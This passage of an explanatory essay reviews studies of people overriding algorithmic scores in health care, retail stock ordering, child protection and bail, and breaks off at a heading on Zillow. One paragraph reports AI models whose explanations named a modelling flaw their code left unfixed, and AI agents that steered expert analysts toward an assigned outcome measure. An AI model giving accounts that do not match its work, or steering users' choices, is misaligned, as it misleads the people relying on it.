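| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Compared with a random choice, actual enrolment raised the share of Black patients by 0.9 percentage points, or about a dozen people, which could easily be chance. Picking the sickest people at each score level would have raised it by 8.6 points, so the doctors closed at most about a tenth of the gap. That rule, shown in the third row, takes the same number of people from each score level as the hospital did, so doctors could have enrolled far more of the sickest patients without any change to the software. The people they enrolled were no sicker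 than a random draw.

Doctors were only partly responsible for this. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had stayed insured. Some doctors may have chosen patients they thought would make good use of the help, which the study did not measure. Doctors reviewed patients one at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice.

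### How the manufacturer and its critics responded

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The teams planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

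The study did not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it.

UnitedHealth defended the software, saying the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was accurate, but the dispute was about whether hospitals should use a cost prediction to find people who need care. The company also said the score was one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge was the most important, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to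 probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. At the hospital in the study, doctors' knowledge had hardly changed who got a place.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the big question was whether the tool or the way people used it was at fault, and pointed out that the study covered a single medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve this limitation for the scores, but they don't show how doctors elsewhere used them. Other hospitals may have used more information than this one did.

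Another objection is that the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The hospital aimed to help the people who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, which the study did not test. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a re-analysis of the researchers' released data, also treats the illness count as an imperfect target. It found that cost misclassifies patients at different rates depending on whether they are in the programme, perhaps because closer supervision leads to more treatment and so to higher bills for the same illnesses. The objection weakens any claim that illness is the right target, but it does not make total cost a better one.

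### Choosing what to predict

Some of the same researchers later developed a procedure based on the case. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) ask organisations to write down each tool's ideal target (what it should predict to inform a decision) and its actual target (what it does predict). Staff may not know the actual target. In the playbook's example, the head of the team using a "risk engine" says only that it predicts risk, but its promotional material shows that it predicts cost.

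The playbook warns that no basic check will reveal a wrong target, because the usual checks compare predictions with the quantity the software was trained on. It recommends drawing a graph with the score along the bottom and a measure of the ideal target up the side, with a separate line for each group. If the lines differ, people in different groups with the same score have different needs. Because every measure of health has flaws, it advises repeating the graph with several measures.

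The right check also depends on the decision. Nearly every emergency department in the United States sorts arrivals with an index that partly reflects how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one medical centre, researchers searched the records for conditions that doctors and nurses had said they would not want to miss. The index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers concentrated on missed cases because an unnecessary early assessment does little harm, whereas in the care programme every place given to a healthier person is one a sicker person doesn't get. Insurers' predictions of length of stay need the same scrutiny.

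Another organisation wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the blood test for it. Treating untested patients as healthy would have repeated the original mistake. The organisation instead trained a model on tested patients, used it to predict results for the rest, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk.

An organisation that has only a proxy can still improve its tool by giving it less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes simple and complex models that predicted medical costs from the hospital study's data. The researchers then tested how well the models identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some predictors could make the models both more accurate by this measure and fairer. Distance from a clinic,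 for example, may predict low spending because people who live far away tend to miss care, so adding it would make a model better at predicting costs but worse at finding sick people.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has recommended that regulators audit such tools by examining their scores, without seeing the code or any trade secrets. Regulators would still need a trustworthy measure of what the tools should be predicting to compare with the scores.

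### Cost-based prediction in 2025 and 2026

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits to stand for health. Spending forecasts can help an insurer set prices and reserves, but may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets extra care, according to *From Data to Wisdom* (2026).

Newer methods make the gap easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested a way to choose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method would suit a hospital with few records, although someone still has to propose the candidate measures.

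Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the scores in a public dataset of artificial records modelled on the hospital's. They converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error overall. When they grouped similar patients, however, the converted score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of records and too much for the rest. These errors cancelled out across the whole dataset. Black patients were more common in the sickest third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within that third. So part of the harm fell on very sick people of both races, and part on Black patients in particular. Because the records are artificial, the audit is better evidence for the method than for the size of either effect.

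Analysts now ask AI models to build predictors like this one. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a modified version of the same artificial records and asked for code to predict costs. The code should have predicted what each patient would cost without the programme, because the programme's help had affected enrolled patients' bills. Without guidance, the six older models got this right in none of 180 attempts, and the five newer ones in 3 of 150. In 60 of those 150 responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. When the researchers described in plain language how the programme affected costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models got it right 99% of the time.

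Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would identify cost as a poor proxy for illness. Analysts may not correct a model that picks the wrong measure. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned each analyst's AI agent to favour.

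## Store managers who change automatic stock orders

Managers at a supermarket chain kept changing a computer's proposed stock orders in the same way, and their changes led researchers to two things the computer's calculation left out. The doctors who could depart from the hospital's risk score did worse, enrolling patients no sicker than a random draw. Merchants at a car-parts retailer rejected a computer's recommendations more than half the time, which lowered the company's profit on average.

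### How the software proposes an order

Automatic replenishment software works out when a shop should order each product, and how much. Each time the shop can order, the software adds up the stock on hand and on its way, and compares the total with a reorder level. That level covers forecast sales until the following order could arrive, plus a buffer in case sales are higher than expected. If the total is below the reorder level, the software proposes enough whole cases to reach it.

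In an invented example, a shop sells six jars of sauce a day. Orders take two days to arrive, and the shop can next order in three days, so its current stock and today's order must together last five days. That takes 30 jars, plus a buffer of 8. The shop has 15 jars and none on the way, so it is 23 short. The jars come in cases of 12, so the software proposes two cases.

The size of the buffer depends on the profit the shop loses when it misses a sale and the cost of storing, and possibly throwing away, an unsold jar. If a missed sale costs €3 and an unsold jar costs €1, the standard formula sets the stock high enough to meet demand 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the time.

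*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes an upmarket European chain where one employee per product group in each shop goes through the system's proposed orders and confirms or changes them. The chain allows changes because staff talk to customers and may learn something that is not in the data. The metric in these systems is the cost of holding stock weighed against the cost of running out, and it does not account for whether anyone is free to unpack the delivery.

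### The cost that the managers counted

At another supermarket chain, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 product-shop combinations across five shops. Managers consistently brought orders forward from the busiest days to quieter ones. How much they did so depended on case size relative to sales, spare shelf space, the number of similar products the shop stocked and how hard demand was to predict. This pattern suggests that managers did not make the changes on a whim.

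van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were allowing for two things that the software left out. One was the labour of handling goods in the shop. The other was the extra sales that a shop makes when its shelves are better stocked. The labour is a large cost. In grocery retailing, work inside the shops costs about as much as warehousing and transport to the shops combined, mainly because unpacking and restocking take so long.

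The order that is cheapest by the software's measure can be the wrong one. In an invented example, a shop needs 100 cases for the weekend. They can arrive on Friday, or on Wednesday for an extra 10 cents a case in storage and tied-up money. Shelving a case costs 80 cents in normal hours and €1.20 in overtime. Staff have time to shelve all 100 cases in normal hours on Wednesday, but only 60 on Friday, so the other 40 would need overtime.

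| Invented example | Extra inventory cost | Shelving labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases on Friday | €0 | €96 | €96 |
| 40 on Wednesday, 60 on Friday | €4 | €80 | €84 |
| All 100 cases on Wednesday | €10 | €80 | €90 |

Software that counts only inventory cost picks the first row, which is the most expensive. A manager who moves the whole order to Wednesday saves €6, and one who moves only the 40 cases that would need overtime saves €12. So a manager can be right to move cases but move too many. If an early case cost more than 40 cents to keep, as fresh food might, the software's order would be the cheapest and overriding it would be a mistake.

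The researchers responded by building the managers' reasoning into the system. They used the statistical relationship between products and managers' changes to write a rule that adjusts each proposed order automatically. In a 2007 working paper on the same shops, van Donselaar and colleagues describe the rule as mimicking the managers. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same number of days' stock on average.

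This is good evidence that the managers' changes followed a pattern, but weaker evidence of why. The researchers inferred labour's role from which orders the managers moved, and all five shops belonged to one chain. *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System* (ten Hagen, 2022), a later student thesis, supports the remedy in a related case. It presents a method, designed for a large Dutch retailer, that brings orders forward to even out the work in the warehouse. On the retailer's data, the method halved the shortage of warehouse capacity without causing major problems in the shops.

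Researchers in other fields cite the supermarket managers as people who used context that an algorithm lacked. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) does this, and also cites judges whose overrides of risk scores were harsher on Black defendants.

### Merchants who kept the wrong car parts

The strongest evidence against letting people override automated decisions comes from a randomised experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The retailer had a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to pick out poorly performing products for removal from particular shops. The company's merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the shops stock, wanted to keep more than half of the products the tool marked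 for removal.

The company could not tell whether the merchants had useful knowledge or were just protecting their own choices. So for each product, it followed the tool in a random 15% of the shops concerned and the merchants in the rest. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The main analysis used the 4,397 products that the tool had marked in at least 30 shops, so that each had enough shops in both groups.

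The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products that had recently come onto the market. The average was negative because most car parts are well established or in decline, and the tool did better on those. The evidence for the gain on new products is also stronger than the evidence for the overall loss. The gain was statistically significant at the 1% level in all of the study's additional checks, while the loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

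A new part has no sales history to forecast from. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. Suppliers therefore learn early which parts are in demand, and the merchants told the researchers in interviews that they talk to suppliers all the time. George Mason University suggests that the retailer could let merchants choose which products to stock and have the software divide them among the shops.

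Studies of other businesses also found mixed results. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites research showing that salespeople raised profits by adjusting head office's prices for car loans, and that managers at a fashion retailer lost revenue by departing from recommended prices. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses added more to the profit from an AI model's recommendations when they gathered and used information that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

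### Patterns that come from a mistake

The supermarket managers' changes formed a pattern because the managers all had the same problem with the software, but a shared misunderstanding also produces a pattern. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals in three shops. Staff cut the software's proposed order 15% of the time if the product had been in stock all week, and 21% of the time if it had run out. This is odd, since a product that has just run out seems a poor candidate for a smaller order.

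The likely cause is censorship bias, which means mistaking sales for demand. For example, a shop might sell all 20 of its pies by Wednesday when it could have sold 35 by Saturday. The software estimates the lost sales and proposes 35, but the employee remembers selling 20 and cuts the order. After allowing for other influences, such as the size of the proposal compared with recent orders, the researchers found that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 8.6% across all decisions.

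The researchers estimate that products ran out 37% of the time when staff cut an order after a stockout, compared with 15% when they cut one at another time. Part of this difference would exist even without the cuts, because a product that has just sold out is more likely to sell out again.

The researchers then used 3,901 later proposals from two other shops to work out what would have happened if the software had refused certain cuts. Staff had made 842 cuts, and 154 of them ended in a stockout.

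| Cuts that the software refuses | Number refused | Number that had led to a stockout | Estimated gain per €1 of extra stock cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | €0.61 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | €1.55 |
| Within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | €4.26 |

Refusing cuts after a stockout gave the best return by far, but 77 of those 128 cuts had done no harm, and some may have been based on good information. The researchers suggest that a warning might be enough. Their figures come from a simulation on past orders, which does not account for customers who would have bought a similar product instead.

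Incentives can also create a pattern in managers' changes. *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, from the American trade publication The Packer, reports that grocery managers override AI forecasts to avoid empty shelves. If managers hear complaints about gaps but not about waste, they all have a reason to order too much. This was less of a risk at the European chain because staff received a fixed salary and a bonus based on the shop's annual profit.

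People also don't reliably step in where they are most needed. In a field experiment on automatic ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers delayed orders the software recommended, placed orders it hadn't recommended and raised quantities. They departed from its recommendations most where its forecasts were precise, and were more inclined to follow them where its forecasts were poor and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers think managers rely on themselves when a task looks easy and on the software when it looks hard. A high rate of overrides for a product therefore doesn't prove the software handles it badly.

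### Rationing overrides

If people have some good reasons to override software and many bad ones, limiting their overrides may make them choose which ones to make. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. The experiment randomly assigned the workers to three groups: one could not change the software's stock decisions, one could change them freely, and one could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine.

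Unrestricted overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers chose better products to override. The limit worked best for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, the same stage at which the car-parts merchants beat their tool. Sales were needed as a guardrail metric because a company that looked only at inventory would have preferred unrestricted overrides.

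Managers can also make bad overrides when they have too many decisions to make. IESE, a business school, describes a tool that recommended prices to managers at the fashion retailer Zara. Most managers were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. After Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more often.

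Some companies measure how often staff accept the software's decisions. The online retailer JD.com calls this the automation rate. *ORPR* (2025) reports that when JD.com's managers chose products for a 30-day trial of a new ordering model in September 2025, they favoured those with a high rate, so that staff changes would not blur the comparison. This made the test cleaner, but the trial provides little evidence about products whose orders staff often change, where the model may be leaving something out. The rate would also make a poor target, since staff could raise it by approving orders they knew to be wrong.

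### Keeping a record of overrides

An organisation can learn from overrides only if it records both what the software proposed and what people ordered. Many systems need to store little else besides the date, product, shop and employee. The study of the five supermarkets found its pattern without any explanations from managers.

Managers' reasons for changing orders help explain patterns in the changes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, recommends recording the algorithm's output and how people interpret and act on it, in both fixed categories and free text. A shop could offer managers a short list of reasons, such as "no staff to unpack", "local event" and "supplier information", with a space for anything else. Managers may pick whichever reason sounds best, so somebody should compare the reasons with the results. For example, "no staff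 to unpack" is believable if the changes cluster on days when the shop pays overtime.

The first check is whether the changes mostly go in one direction. Suppose managers change the delivery dates of 100 orders. If they were acting at random, about 50 deliveries would move earlier and 50 later, and the chance of 80 or more moving earlier would be less than one in a billion. If 80 do move earlier, the next check is who moved them. If one manager moved most of them, it may be a personal habit. If managers in different shops make the same change to the same kinds of product, they are probably responding to something they have in common, perhaps a cost the ordering system leaves out, a badly designed bonus or a shared mistake.

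To decide among these, the company has to judge the changes by something other than the software's own objective. In the example of the 100 cases, moving 40 of them to Wednesday adds €4 to the inventory cost, so a report on inventory alone would show the best decision as a small loss. The comparison should also include overtime, waste and missed sales. If enough decisions are at stake, the company can follow the overrides in some randomly chosen shops but not in others, then compare the results for each type of product, as the car-parts retailer did.

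Managers' changes to orders are probably noise if they are scattered and don't improve results, and a limit or a warning may reduce them. If the changes follow a pattern that improves results, the company has a reason to change the software's objective, and can then use the log to test the new one. For example, if the company adds the cost of Friday labour to the objective and managers still move their orders to Wednesday, that cost doesn't fully explain why they move them.

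## Child-protection workers who see a risk score

People who screen reports of child abuse and neglect seldom learn whether they were right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners hear nothing more about a family after making their recommendation, except in rare cases where a child dies or nearly dies, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024).

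American child-protection agencies receive reports about roughly a tenth of the country's children each year and cannot visit every family. A screener or a small team has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or close it without a visit ("screen out"). A wrong decision can leave a child with somebody who is hurting them, or put a safe family through an intrusive investigation. Pennsylvania law, for example, requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it, so screeners in Allegheny County mostly decide about neglect.

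Child-protection workers in Allegheny County make more than 80 decisions a day. Before 2016 they could look up hundreds of facts about the people named in a report, such as earlier reports, foster-care placements and arrests. But they had little guidance on how to weigh these facts, and the county could not tell whether they had looked them up. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20.

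### What the score predicts

Child-protection agencies aim to keep children safe, but they have no direct record of which children are safe, so the tool's first version used two proxies. One model predicted whether a court would place the child in foster care within two years, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again. Each step on the scale covered a twentieth of the cases, and the screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

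A repeat report shows that somebody was worried enough to call, which depends partly on who is watching the family. The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat reports. In its review of research on such tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that high scores on this model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan and Jiang, 2019) dates the change of target to December 2018.

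Removal is a stronger sign of danger, and Grimon and Mills describe it as one of the firmer indicators in agencies' own records. But it is also a decision by the child-protection system. If agencies remove children from some families too readily, a model that predicts removal accurately will give those families high scores, just as the hospital's software gave low scores to patients on whom the health system spent too little. Allegheny County's public *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page does not distinguish removal from harm, and describes the score as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

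### A fault in Allegheny's scores

Soon after the tool was introduced, a database fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether workers notice errors in real cases, because showing them false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

Database queries for details of a family's history sometimes wrongly returned zero. The researchers recalculated each score from the correct records, so every report had a shown score, which the worker saw on screen, and an assessed score, which the tool should have produced. The two were usually the same or close. A few differences had a cause other than error, such as investigators changing their view of who the alleged perpetrator was.

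An error mattered most when it moved a child's removal score across 18. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. A high score for repeat reports alone did not trigger this rule. In an invented example, a child has been in foster care twice and should score 19 for removal, but the fault turns the placements into zeros, so the screen shows 12. The worker can then close the report without a supervisor's approval. If the screen shows 19 when the correct score is 12, a worker who wants to close the report has to persuade a supervisor.

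When reports showed the same score, workers investigated them at different rates depending on whether the score was right or wrong, so they were not simply following the score.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

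Workers and supervisors overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They still investigated most of the mislabeled families. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a family whose correct score was 17 could need a visit anyway.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, they investigated less often only if it was in the top group. General caution can't explain the first result, because it would have raised the rate for every report showing the same score, so the workers must have known something about the particular families.

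The workers had information that the score lacked or had wrong. They knew what the caller had alleged, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. This may explain why they caught scores that were too low more easily than scores that were too high. A worker who finds two foster placements in the file has a definite reason to distrust a score of 12, but nothing in the file stands out when a score is too high.

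The assessed score only predicts removal or another report, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was good. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what investigators did next. Among investigated families with a shown score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services for more than half of those whose shown score was too low and for 15% of the rest. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them. But they work for the same agency as the screeners, and their findings cover only the families that screeners chose to investigate.

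People in other jobs may miss different errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

The tool had still changed the workers' decisions. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among reports that met the mandatory standard rose from 58% to 71%. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a later version of the score and found that the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children with the same score fell by 48%, mostly among high-risk reports. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied only the first months and found no significant change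 in racial disparities.

### What workers think the score means

The county's review summarises a 2022 interview study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, who found that Allegheny's screeners did not know which facts went into the score or how much each counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Screeners used the details of the allegation to piece together what was happening in the family, then used that account to decide whether to rely on the score. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback, so what they had noticed was unlikely to reach the people who could change the tool.

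*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. These give a more direct view of the workers' reasoning because they don't depend on what workers remember. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, but showed no objection in principle to using one.

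These complaints are largely accurate, since such scores come mostly from a family's history, but they don't make every override right. Wildeman and his co-authors describe workers' reasons for overriding scores as rationalisations, and a worker could use "the score lacks context" to justify any decision. Checking whether the context workers add helps children requires an outcome measure from outside the discussion.

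### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills used such a measure in a randomised trial in another large Colorado county, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports, and they could look up a score for only half of the households. The trial assigned each household to a group at random when it first came up, and kept it there if it was reported again. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

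The score predicted removal within two years. Before anyone looked it up, a team member read aloud the allegation, which was not one of the model's inputs. Managers encouraged teams to use the score but did not require it, and the notes show that teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. The scale was easy to misread, since a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. Teams appear to have discussed the score but not the percentage.

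Grimon and Mills judged the results by statewide hospital records. These records are a strongly independent measure of outcomes because the agency does not produce them, the tool's developers did not have them, and the teams could not look up a child's medical history. The researchers counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They had registered six kinds of visit in advance as signs of possible abuse or neglect.

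| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | -13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | -21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | -12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | -44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | -34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | -16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All six measures fell, but none meets that standard on its own. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had not registered a way of combining the six, and their other methods gave p-values of up to 0.10. The estimated fall in injuries was 29% in an earlier draft and is 21% in the February 2026 version.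 The trial is good evidence that the score reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The agency's own records would have given a less clear answer. Repeat reports fell by about 5%, which could easily be chance. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that repeat reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare, so outcomes from outside the agency are essential. A similar trial in Douglas County was too small to detect effects on children. It assigned the score by team and day, so a family that was reported again could switch groups.

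### Better choices without following the score

When the Colorado teams had the score, they chose different children to investigate at each level of the score, but they did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills report that investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer hospital visits of the six kinds afterwards if the team had the score. Since nobody intervened in those families, the difference must come from which children the teams left out.

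One possible reason is that the children at highest risk may not be the ones a visit helps most. In an invented example, one child has a 40% chance of harm whether or not an investigator comes, because the agency visited last month and the family already has help. Another has a 15% chance, which a visit would cut to 5%. A risk score ranks the first child higher, but a visit does more for the second. During the previous year, investigators in the trial county had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score.

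The score also seems to have changed what teams talked about. Their notes referred more often to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all the improvement came in complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation, but they cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the same attention.

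Children's outcomes improved while workers' agreement with the score hardly changed. An agency that judged the tool by how closely workers followed it would have missed the improvement.

### Estimating how the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm alone decided whom to investigate. State law requires investigating some reports regardless of the score, and prohibits investigating allegations that don't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated.

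They used the children whose teams had no score, and compared the teams' choices with the algorithm's. Suppose there are 100 children and the teams' choices are unrelated to the score, which was roughly true in this county. The groups would then be about this size:

| Invented example | Team investigated | Team did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would investigate | 9 | 21 |
| Algorithm would not | 21 | 49 |

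Hospital records show the outcome for the 58 children on whom the team and the algorithm agree. Estimating outcomes for the other 42 requires assumptions. For the 21 whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that leaving them alone would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For the 21 whom only the algorithm would have chosen, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

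Under realistic values, teams that saw the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, even though the assumption favoured the algorithm. The difference was not statistically significant. The estimate shows that letting the algorithm decide alone is unlikely to have brought a large gain, but not that teams with the score do better than the algorithm.

A second calculation bears on Allegheny's rule for high scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the difference was at most about 0.1. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have raised total investigations by a fifth, to reach children who, with the tool in use, were doing about as well as the others.

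Following the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than the workers investigated. Workers without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap closed when workers had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is uncertain.

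### The Northampton trial

Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, ran a trial with a different pattern of results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual case records. When the county announced its plan for the tool, The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* described the score as a prediction of a child's future involvement with child welfare.

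With the score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and little changed for the others. So Northampton's supervisors acted on high scores, while Colorado's teams mainly changed which children they picked among those with the same score. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

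All these outcomes come from the child-protection system. More placements among high-scoring children show that the score influenced decisions, but not whether those children needed foster care, which is a drastic step. The fall in later reports is better evidence of safety, but Allegheny dropped this type of measure as a target, and in Colorado it barely moved while hospital visits fell. A child in foster care may also be reported less often because they no longer live with the family. Hospital records would help show whether the children were safer.

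### Bail judges who overrode a score

The child-protection results are more favourable to human judgement than the best-known study of American bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022). In these decisions, a judge chooses whether to release a defendant before trial, and an algorithm gives a recommendation based on the risk of misconduct, such as missing court. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

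The comparison is difficult because a detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody can observe whether the detention was necessary. The researchers had to estimate the unobserved outcomes, as Grimon and Mills did for children who were not investigated.

The successful minority of judges were more likely to use relevant facts that the algorithm did not have. The others were more likely to overreact to striking events, as a judge might after hearing that somebody they had released had committed a violent crime. Such an event is a poor guide to the next defendant. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they did not assign judges to reason in one way or the other. Grimon and Mills cite the study twice, once for questionable overrides and once for experts who correct an algorithm with context it lacks.

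### When discretion helped

The Allegheny and Colorado workers both had information about the case that the score left out, and a routine that brought it to their attention. Having such information is not enough, since the hospital's doctors also knew things that the risk score left out but seldom used that knowledge. The doctors could go without considering most patients, whereas a child-protection worker has to consider the allegation in every report.

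Access to the original records probably matters more than understanding the model. Colorado's workers knew what went into the score and what it predicted. Allegheny's did not, yet they still caught many errors because they could look up the facts themselves. Allegheny's tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that listing the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

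In Colorado, workers saw the allegation before the score, they had to agree as a group, and managers didn't penalise anyone for ignoring the score. Any of these conditions may have helped. The trial gives some support to group discussion in particular, because the score reduced disparities more in larger teams. But nobody assigned these conditions at random, so their separate effects are unknown. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) still describe the evidence on how such tools affect everyday practice as limited.

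The Allegheny staff who caught the wrong scores had learned to read case files before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Child-protection agencies have high turnover, so within a few years most screeners may never have worked without a score. An agency could test new staff's judgment by asking some of them to record a decision before they see the score, then comparing those decisions with hospital records a year later. The comparison would also show screeners how their decisions turned out, which they don't learn now.

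## Zillow's automated house buying

Screeners in Allegheny County could depart from a family's score, and their decision usually stood. The US property company Zillow also employed people to check an algorithm's house prices, but according to former staff, in 2021 it began automatically adding money to the prices these employees had settled on. Zillow bought almost 24,000 homes that year, and the division that bought them lost $881 million before tax.

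### How the business made money

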